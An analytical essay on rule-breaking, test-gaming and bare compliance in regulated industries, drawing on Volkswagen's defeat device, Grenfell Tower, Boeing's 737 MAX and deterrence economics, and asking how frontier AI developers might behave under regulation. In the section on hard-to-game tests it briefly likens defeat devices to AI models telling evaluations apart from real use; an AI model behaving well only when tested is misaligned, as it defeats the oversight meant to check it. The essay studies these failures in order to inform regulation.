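# Corner-cutting and bare compliance in regulated industries, and what they suggest about AI developers

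## What does it mean to do only what the rules require?

Governments regulate industries such as aviation, car making, banking, medicines and energy because mistakes there can badly hurt people who had no part in making them. Some regulated firms have broken the rules, some have followed them to the letter while ignoring their purpose, and some have lobbied to weaken them. Others have gone well beyond what the law required. Governments are now writing rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Will those companies do the least the rules allow and press for weaker ones, as some firms in older industries have? Their own record under binding law is still short, so the long, well-documented record of the older industries is the natural basis for a forecast, provided the comparison holds.

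### Four kinds of conduct

Imagine a factory that uses a solvent and releases wastewater into a river. The law limits the solvent in that water to 10 milligrams per litre. An inspector takes a sample once a month, on a date the managers know in advance.

If the managers let the water run at 15 milligrams and hope that nobody notices, they commit a violation, meaning conduct that breaks a binding rule. If they instead hold back the dirtiest batches until the inspector has left, so that the sample contains 8 milligrams while the month's average is 20, they are gaming, which means arranging to satisfy a test or measure without achieving what it is supposed to show. Whether gaming is legal depends on the rule's wording. Here, the managers are breaking the law if the 10-milligram limit applies at all times, but not if it applies only to the monthly sample.

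Now suppose the water runs at 9.9 milligrams every day, whether or not an inspector is there. The factory's engineers know that fish downstream start to die at 6 milligrams and that a better filter would solve the problem, but the law does not require the filter and the managers do not buy it. This is bare compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule at the lowest cost, with no further effort towards its purpose. If the managers buy the filter and bring the water down to 5 milligrams, they over-comply, which means they do more than a binding rule requires.

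The four kinds are ordered by how much the firm respects the rule, which is not quite the same as how much harm it does. A factory at 10.5 milligrams breaks the law but does less damage than one that reaches 20 by exploiting a legal loophole. Bare compliance is not a fault in itself. If the regulator has set the limit well, a factory at 9.9 milligrams is doing what society wanted, and further spending might be waste. Bare compliance becomes a problem when the rule covers only part of the hazard, or when the firm knows something about the danger that the regulator does not.

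### Four kinds of rule

The minimum a firm must do to comply depends on how the regulator wrote the rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they apply to the planning stage of a firm's work, the work itself or its result.

Some rules prescribe a design, such as a law that orders every factory to fit a particular filter. Bare compliance then means fitting that filter, even if the factory has since switched to a solvent that the filter does not catch. Such rules are easy to check, and they work tolerably well where firms are similar and the technology is stable. But they give firms little reason to look for anything better.

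A rule can instead set a result, like the 10-milligram limit, and leave the method to the firm. A barely compliant factory then finds the cheapest way to get down to 9.9 milligrams. Meeting this kind of rule usually costs less than following a prescribed design, but the rule only works if the regulator can measure the result. If the regulator measures a stand-in, such as one sample a month, the firm can game the measurement.

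Regulators often require a management plan when results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for a single design. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to list the hazards in their plants, find the points at which they can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. Bare compliance with such a rule can mean producing a document and doing little else. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it. Firms don't have to follow the plan, and the public cannot read it. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, though "at least some" could mean very few, and the state designed the process to find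 savings that made economic sense for the firms anyway.

Forcing firms to carry out their plans can discourage them from studying their plants in the first place, as Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with a calculation. Suppose a study of the plant has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, and a firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now add a one-in-ten chance that the study reveals an improvement that benefits only the public, and that the regulator then makes the firm spend $2 million on it. The average value of the study falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not doing it. A firm that has already done the study has a reason to hide what it found. Regulators therefore need access to the reasoning behind a plan and enough expertise to judge it. They may lack that expertise. In 2002 the audit office of the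 US Congress reported that inspectors in meat plants typically did not have the technical knowledge to evaluate the plants' plans.

The last kind is the disclosure rule, which requires a firm to publish or report information but sets no safety level. Our factory could release 50 milligrams per litre, publish that figure accurately every year, and comply in full. Whether this counts as success depends on what lawmakers wanted. If they wanted an informed public, publishing the figure achieves that. If they hoped publicity would embarrass managers into cleaning up, it is only a first step. Coglianese and Lazer class such rules as an elementary form of management rule.

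### When skipping a safety measure pays

The standard economic explanation for why a firm would stop at the minimum, or fall below it, goes back to Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere, so offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and economists have since applied it to firms.

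For a firm that only counts money, the rule of decision is short. It adopts a safety measure when

*C* < *pF* + *qL*

where *C* is the cost of the measure, *p* the chance that the firm has to pay a penalty if it goes without, *F* the size of the penalty, *q* the chance of an accident, and *L* the loss that the firm itself would bear in that accident. The product *pF* is the expected penalty. (The formula assumes, for simplicity, that the measure removes both risks entirely.)

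Suppose the factory could install a treatment and containment system for $40 million. Without it, over the life of the equipment, the firm faces a 10% chance of a $100 million fine and a 1% chance of a burst tank that would cost it $1 billion. Each risk has an expected cost of $10 million, so skipping the system costs $20 million on average and saves $40 million, and the firm skips it. If the regulator hires more inspectors and the chance of the fine rises to 40%, the expected loss becomes $50 million and the firm installs the system. The firm breaks even when the chance of the fine is 30%. If that chance stayed at 10%, the fine would have to exceed $300 million before the firm would install the system.

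This sum counts only the firm's own losses, so it leaves out any damage to the river that no court charges to the factory, however large. It is also an idealisation, since real firms do not always calculate, and some drift into danger without anyone choosing it. But it is a useful guide to firms' incentives, and it shows why detection matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) runs a similar calculation for India's data-protection law, using illustrative figures: compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the damage to reputation is 1 billion. At those figures, a firm should comply whenever the chance that it will both have a breach and be punished for it is above about 3%. If firms still ignore the law, it is probably because the regulator is too weak to catch them, and raising the maximum fine would do little to change that.

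In the formula, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling the fine. Judges have long believed that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment, and Becker showed that this would be true of offenders who like taking risks. State data on seven serious crimes, including burglary and car theft, fitted that pattern, but we can infer little from them about a corporation's appetite for risk. Becker also pointed out that governments may be tempted to catch few offenders and fine them very heavily. This looks cheaper because police and courts cost money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing.

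That economy fails if the offender cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed parties that can cause more harm than their assets can cover. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

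In the factory example, suppose a burst tank would do $5 billion of harm, still with a 1% chance, and the law makes the firm liable for all of it. A firm rich enough to pay faces an expected loss of $50 million from the accident alone, so it installs the $40 million system even if no inspector ever visits. A firm with $500 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from the same accident is $5 million. Adding the original $10 million expected penalty brings the total to $15 million, still less than the price of the system.

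In Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for any harm it causes takes no care if its assets are low enough, and more care as they grow. Firms' tendency to take too little care is weaker where they are liable only if they were careless, since proper care then frees them from liability. Compulsory insurance can help, because the premium makes the firm pay in advance for harm it could never cover afterwards. But insurance can also reduce care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, because the premium then does not reward care and the firm no longer has even its own assets at stake. Shavell's other remedies include minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, criminal penalties and direct safety rules.

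Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability and asks whether it applies to frontier AI. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but the start-ups plausibly could not. The company finances date from mid-2025, before much of the start-ups' later growth, and Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in insurance being compulsory. Trout also considers inability to pay a smaller problem for the leading developers than the race for market share.

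Competition matters because a firm that pays for safety can be undercut by one that doesn't. If the factory makes 4 million tonnes of product over the life of its new system, the $40 million adds $10 to the cost of each tonne. A rival that skipped the system can charge $10 less per tonne until it has an accident, and with a 1% chance of one, it probably never will. Trout adds that much safety research is a fixed cost paid up front, so the more firms share a market, the less each one sells and the less it earns back on that research.

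In the theory set out in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), however, businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it proves unsafe. They will therefore pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises what the developer spends on safety. This is compatible with Trout's argument. Customers will reward a careful supplier if they can recognise safety and suffer when it is missing. People downstream of a factory buy nothing from it, so they cannot reward it for being careful, and Trout expects the market to provide the least discipline for this kind of harm to outsiders.

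### Regulatory capture

A firm can also try to change the rules, by seeking a looser limit, fewer inspectors or a lower maximum fine. If $5 million of lobbying would make the $40 million system unnecessary, a firm that cares only about money will lobby. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the regulated industry's interests over the public's.

The idea of regulatory capture goes back to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase. ProMarket (2021), the magazine of the Stigler Center in Chicago, explains that capture happens because producers are few, well informed and able to act together, while consumers are many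 and mostly unaware of what a rule costs them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology moves fast, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

Stigler's famous sentence is too sweeping, as another essay in ProMarket observes, and Stigler himself accepted that some regulation is plainly a burden on the industry concerned. Capture also doesn't always make rules laxer. The industries Stigler described mostly wanted the state to protect them from rivals. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. A strict rule can therefore be a result of capture too, and telling whether it is requires some knowledge of who asked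 for it and whom it burdens.

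## What happens when a product only has to pass a test?

Regulators cannot watch every engine, wall or chimney all the time, so they rely on tests. A firm that knows what a test measures and when it will happen can prepare for it, as the managers of the imaginary factory did for the inspector's monthly visit. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented real case.

### Volkswagen's two-mode diesels

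In 2005 Volkswagen decided to start selling diesel cars in large numbers in the United States. The obstacle was nitrogen oxides, gases in diesel exhaust that damage the lungs and help form smog. In a 2016 statement about a shareholder lawsuit, Volkswagen put the strictest US limit at 31 milligrams per kilometre, about a sixth of what Europe then allowed.

To sell a model in the US, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and to sell it in California it needs another from the California Air Resources Board. The carmaker runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds, and submits the results. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, describes how Volkswagen dealt with this test in a statement of facts that the company accepted as true.

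In 2006 managers in Volkswagen's engine department realised that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new limits and attract enough American buyers. Their engineers adapted software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, to recognise the speed pattern of the official test. During a test, the car ran in a mode that kept nitrogen oxides within the limit. The rest of the time, the emission controls did much less and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. US law bans such software as a "defeat device".

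The cheating gave customers benefits they would notice. Audi's larger engines cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, and the software injected less of it on the road than in the test. The car could then carry a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the boot, and go further between services.

Some engineers objected. In May 2006, one warned colleagues by email that the function was pure test-cheating and could "absolutely not be used" in its current form. That autumn, others took their doubts to the Volkswagen brand's head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and essentially told those present not to get caught.

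In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior managers, who told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then changed the software so that the car started in road mode and entered test mode only when it detected a test. They made the detection more reliable by checking the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

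### How researchers exposed the software

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that low nitrogen oxide emissions were feasible, and chose diesels sold in the US to prove it, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), who carried out the road tests. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and hills. The team also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

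In road tests, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third met the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The two dirtier cars, both Volkswagens, comfortably passed the official test in the California regulator's laboratory. A broken catalyst could not explain the difference, because it would have raised emissions in the laboratory too, and the team had found no fault codes in any of the cars. Cold engines, which normally pollute more, could not explain it either, because the team had warmed the engines up before the road tests. Thompson and colleagues called the cars A, B and C and warned against drawing conclusions about any others.

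California's regulator spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation. Company employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered a recall that did not reduce emissions enough. In April 2014, a task force briefed a senior manager on the fine per vehicle that Volkswagen might face if regulators found the software. The regulators' power to withhold a certificate seems to have been the most effective pressure. ProPublica's *How VW Paid $25 Billion for Dieselgate and Got Off Easy* reports that they refused to let Volkswagen sell its 2016 diesels until they got better answers. In August 2015, an employee defied instructions and told the California regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the case public on 18 September. Around the same time, employees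 at Volkswagen and Audi were destroying documents.

### Penalties and convictions

Volkswagen sold about 585,000 of the cars in the US. *Litigation*, a note to Volkswagen's 2015 accounts, puts the worldwide total at about 11 million, including about 8.5 million in the European Union.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of about $11 billion for car owners and a fund to offset the pollution. Federal sentencing guidelines had recommended a criminal fine of at least $17 billion, but prosecutors took off about 20% for cooperation and then credited the company for the $11 billion. German authorities fined it another €1 billion in 2018, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Group Fined an Additional $1.18 Billion for Emissions Cheating*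 (2018). IAV, an engineering firm that helped write the software, agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

Cases against individuals have taken longer. In 2017 US judges sent two employees to prison, James Liang for 40 months and Oliver Schmidt for seven years. A Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, a suspended sentence in 2023. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison. The last of the Braunschweig trials, against six former executives and employees, was under way in November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

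Volkswagen has also sought money from its former leaders. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, agreed to pay the company €11.2 million, and Stadler agreed to pay €4.1 million (Fung, *Volkswagen settles with former executives over Dieselgate*). Stadler's share of the damage was around €300 million, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026). In October 2026 an appeal court in Celle ruled the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement invalid, so what he owes is undecided again.

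### Why earlier penalties did not deter

Volkswagen's method had a precedent. In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, which together held 95% of the US market, settled charges that they had fitted defeat devices to 1.3 million engines. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the engines met the limit for nitrogen oxides during the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times that limit on the highway. The companies denied wrongdoing and maintained that the EPA had known about their designs, as the headline of Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* suggests. Some scholars later argued that the agency had used the lawsuit to get emission cuts it could not get by writing a rule, though *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* defends the case as ordinary enforcement.

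Coglianese and Nash argue in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the truck-engine case should have prepared the EPA for Volkswagen. They cite estimates that the trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. Why did such a large and public case not deter Volkswagen?

Part of the answer is probably that the penalties per vehicle were small. The 1998 penalty was the largest in US environmental law history, yet it came to about $64 an engine. Volkswagen had also paid a penalty long before that. PBS's *Volkswagen isn't first auto company accused of rigging tests* reports that in 1973 the EPA found that about 25,000 Volkswagens had temperature-sensitive switches that turned off emission controls.

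| Case | Vehicles or engines | Penalty | Per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 1973 | 25,000 | $120,000 | $5 |
| General Motors, 1995 | 500,000 | $45 million (whole settlement) | $90 |
| Truck-engine makers, 1998 | 1.3 million | $83.4 million | $64 |
| Highest earlier fine, according to Volkswagen, 2014 | 1.1 million | $100 million | $91 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | 585,000 | $4.3 billion | $7,350 |

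The truck-engine makers also had to spend more than $900 million on cleaner engines, recalls, testing and research. That brings the cost to about $800 an engine, although some of the money went on technology they would have needed for later standards anyway.

A firm that cares only about money has little to fear from selling cars that pollute too much except the expected penalty, because nobody can trace a particular asthma attack to a particular car. If the penalty is $91 a car and emission controls that work cost more than that, the firm would save money by cheating even if it were certain to be caught.

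Volkswagen also had little reason to expect that anyone would catch it. The 1998 settlement made the truck-engine makers, which had exploited the gap between testing and actual use, pass extra tests. Kappanna (2015), in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, notes that the settlement led to emission standards for trucks in actual use. But carmakers still had to pass only a laboratory test with a published speed pattern, so they could exploit the same gap.

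It is not known whether anyone at Volkswagen did this calculation in 2006. The $91 figure comes from advice the company received in 2015, when cars with the software had been on the road for years. Volkswagen also had a motive to publicise the figure, because it was arguing in court that it could not have foreseen a fine large enough to move its share price. But the instruction not to get caught shows that at least one manager in 2006 understood there was something to hide.

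It is too early to tell whether the far larger penalties since 2015 deter better. Cummins, one of the companies that settled in 1998, was again accused of using defeat devices, this time in pickup trucks, and agreed in January 2024 to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act. The Department of Justice's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees to* says the company must also recall more than 600,000 of the trucks. But the earliest of them date from 2013, before Volkswagen's exposure, so Volkswagen's $4.3 billion in penalties could not have deterred Cummins' engineers when they designed those trucks.

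### Legal gaming: fuel consumption in Europe

In the same 2016 statement, Volkswagen said that every carmaker's vehicles emit more on the road than on the test bench, and that this does not prove a violation. That is true, and the gap can grow very wide without anyone breaking the law. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* compares designing products to pass a test to "teaching to the test".

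European fuel consumption figures are a good example. In 2009 the European Union adopted limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, which in effect limited fuel consumption, and it measured both with an old laboratory test. The test procedure let carmakers send in a light version of the model, pump up its tyres, fully charge its battery beforehand and pick the most favourable temperature within the permitted range. Each step lowered the official figure without saving the owner any fuel. The ICCT's series of reports *From Laboratory to Road* found that new cars used about 9% more fuel than the official figure in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015.

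A gap of that size can cancel out most of an apparent improvement. Suppose a model's official fuel consumption falls from 7 litres per 100 kilometres to 5, a cut of 29%. If the gap widens from 9% to 42% over the same period, the fuel drivers burn falls from 7.6 litres to 7.1, a cut of only 7%. Some of the gap comes from traffic and air conditioning rather than gaming. But driving habits change slowly and are unlikely to explain such a fast rise.

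Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee studied the effects in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), using records of fuel purchases by Dutch drivers. They too found a steep increase in gaming. They then built a model of the car market to work out who gained. Gaming hurts buyers by misleading them about running costs, but it is cheaper than building a more efficient engine, and competition forces carmakers to pass on some of the saving in lower prices. Under a wide range of assumptions, buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost from the bad information, even when they believed the official figures. The harm fell on everyone else, through carbon dioxide that the policy was supposed to prevent.

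This result comes from simulations and depends on how strongly competition pushes prices down. If it is right, we should be less confident that customers will discipline a firm that games its tests. They may not notice, and may have little reason to mind if they do.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible insulation and panels with a plastic core. The public Grenfell Tower Inquiry, led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold these products.

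Arconic made the panels from two thin sheets of aluminium around a polyethylene core. Builders could rivet them flat to a wall or, as at Grenfell Tower, fold them into boxes called cassettes and hang them on rails. Fire tests from 2004 onwards showed that the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the riveted panels. According to the Inquiry, Arconic deliberately concealed this from the market from 2005 until after the fire. It did not give the bad results to the British Board of Agrément, a certification body whose 2008 certificate did not distinguish between the two forms.

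Celotex supplied most of the insulation. To sell it for tall buildings, the company wanted to pass a test in which a laboratory builds a section of wall several storeys high and sets fire to it. Its first wall failed in early 2014. Celotex added fire-resistant boards at critical points in the second, which passed that May. The company then marketed the insulation as suitable for buildings over 18 metres without mentioning the boards. The Inquiry found that the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, had been complicit.

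Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the tower's cladding, had passed the same kind of test in 2005. A pass applied only to the exact wall tested, but Kingspan told customers they could use the product on any tall building. It also changed the product's composition and kept relying on the old test, even after walls containing the new version had burned fiercely in later tests. It withdrew the 2005 result in 2020.

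Several organisations could have stopped this. The Inquiry criticised the British Board of Agrément for being too willing to accommodate the manufacturers who were its customers. It also criticised a national body representing local building inspectors, which had repeated Kingspan's claims in its own certificates. Government officials were also warned in 2001, when a test commissioned by the responsible department showed that panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. The department neither published the result nor tightened the rules.

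Arconic rejects the claim that it sold an unsafe product. Kingspan has admitted serious failings in its British insulation business but says that they did not cause the fire. A public inquiry cannot rule on criminal or civil liability, but its findings are among the most thorough accounts of how firms game tests when they can choose what to test, try again after a failure and keep the failure secret. The insulation makers could change the design of the wall they tested, so they did not need anything like the secret software that Volkswagen used to get its cars through a standard test.

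### When the monitor is off

The Volkswagen and Grenfell cases came to light because something went badly wrong for the firms or their customers, so they cannot show how common gaming is. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) avoids this problem by studying a whole monitoring system. Under the US Clean Air Act, many sites measure fine particles only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance.

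Zou used satellite readings of haze to measure pollution on the other five days. He compared monitored days with unmonitored ones in the same places. The six-day cycle shifts through the week, so it covers every day of the week equally often, and ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends cancel out. If nobody were responding to the monitoring schedule, the air should have been equally clean on monitored and unmonitored days.

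The air was about 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days. The difference was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaching the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some governments were helping to keep the readings down.

The effect is small on average. If pollution is 1.6% higher on five days out of six, the official record understates the true average by about 1.3%, which matters mainly to places close to the limit. The satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere rather than the particles people breathe at ground level, and they cannot identify the factories responsible. Some of the response may have been legal, such as asking residents to drive less on a monitored day. But the study finds a weaker version of the imaginary factory's behavior in ordinary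 places with no known scandal.

### What makes a test hard to game

The cheapest improvement is to stop announcing test dates. Running a monitor on one day in six, with the days chosen at random and kept secret, would cost about the same as running it on a fixed calendar, and a polluter would have to keep emissions low every day to be sure of a good reading. The content of the test has to be unpredictable too, because Volkswagen's software recognised the test's speed pattern and did not need to know the date. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers that it would add checks designed to find defeat devices, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported.

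A defeat device relies on differences between a test and ordinary driving, which testing under real conditions removes. Evaluators of AI models have a similar reason to want tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. Europe was moving toward on-road testing before the scandal broke. The ICCT (2014) gathered road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, and most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a group already preparing on-road tests for the European Commission. New models in the EU have had to pass an on-road test since 2017.

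The drawback of road tests is that conditions vary. In the West Virginia tests, the same car could emit five times the limit on one route and twenty times on another, and a manufacturer can blame the hills, the traffic or the driver. A laboratory test is repeatable, which makes it easier to defend in court. Regulators therefore have good reason to keep the laboratory test and add a road test, and a large gap between the two results is a warning sign. The EU's first on-road limits allowed generously for this variation, letting cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

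Surprise and realism do little if the tester would rather not find anything. The laboratory and certifiers in the Grenfell case served the manufacturers as customers, like auditors who depend on fees from the firms they audit. The West Virginia team also had a client, the ICCT, but the ICCT did not sell cars. It had hoped diesels would do well, and it still published the results when they did badly.

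## What happens when firms certify themselves or pay their own inspectors?

The organisations that tested and certified Grenfell Tower's cladding were separate from the manufacturers but depended on them for fees. Some regulators go further and accept self-certification, in which the regulated firm, or people it employs, declares that its product meets the rules. American aircraft makers have long certified much of their own work, and flying became very safe during that time, but then two almost new Boeing aircraft crashed within five months.

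### The Boeing 737 MAX

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, called it partisan and argued that Congress should instead act on aviation experts' recommendations. That is a reason to be careful with the report's judgements, but much of its evidence consists of Boeing's own emails, minutes and test records.

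Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new jet, the A320neo. It chose to put larger engines on the 737, a design the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first approved in 1967, and sell the result as the 737 MAX. The advantage for airlines was that pilots could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator if the FAA agreed it was similar enough to the previous model.

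Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing would have to take at least $1 million off the price of each 737 MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines, its American launch customer, if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders by early 2017 and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The project's chief engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed display that Boeing already used on its 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

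The new engines made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The MAX had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

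In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

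At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

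Boeing never repeated its safety analysis for the more powerful version of MCAS. The chief engineer, one of the two managers who approved that version, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. If so, nobody at the top knowingly accepted the full risk. At least part of the failure may then have been normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed.

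The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off in the same plane and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. MCAS activated four times and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

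### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA delegates part of the checking of a new aircraft to some of the manufacturer's employees. These employees, called authorised representatives, can confirm on the FAA's behalf that designs and systems meet its requirements. Boeing pays its representatives, who work alongside the engineers whose designs they check.

At least four of Boeing's representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not report it to the FAA. One representative had agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings. Colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, and the FAA never heard about them. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived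 "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Some of this may have been within the rules. Boeing told the committee it did not have to share the documents containing the simulator result, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested the MAX had met the FAA's regulations. If they were right, keeping the result from the regulator was bare compliance. Presenting MCAS as part of an older system to attract less scrutiny looks more like gaming the rules.

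The MAX's approved design included an alert that told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its supplier that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the software in 2020, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines, and by the time of the Lion Air crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA's safety regulations had not required the alert, but once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to supply it in working order, as the head of the FAA later confirmed.

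Taking the work away from Boeing's employees might not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's engineers at Boeing's request, in one case over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft FAA survey from February 2020, 43% of the safety staff who replied believed the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. The House committee called the result regulatory capture.

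### The prosecution and the return of Boeing's powers

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. The fine made up $243.6 million of that. This was far less than the grounding cost Boeing, and within the range of what it might have owed Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training.

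In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and prosecutors later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal. The Justice Department then reached a new settlement that required no guilty plea, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the department's request.

Boeing has also regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates, a power it lost after the crashes. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that from 20 July 2026 the company could again issue them for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A separate type certificate records approval of the design itself. The FAA had taken full control of airworthiness certificates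 for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when it had concerns about production quality.

Even an honest inspector checking finished MAX aircraft would not have stopped MCAS, because it was part of the design that the FAA had approved. Aircraft with the broken alert, however, did not match their approved design, and Boeing delivered about 200 of them before the FAA took control of the certificates.

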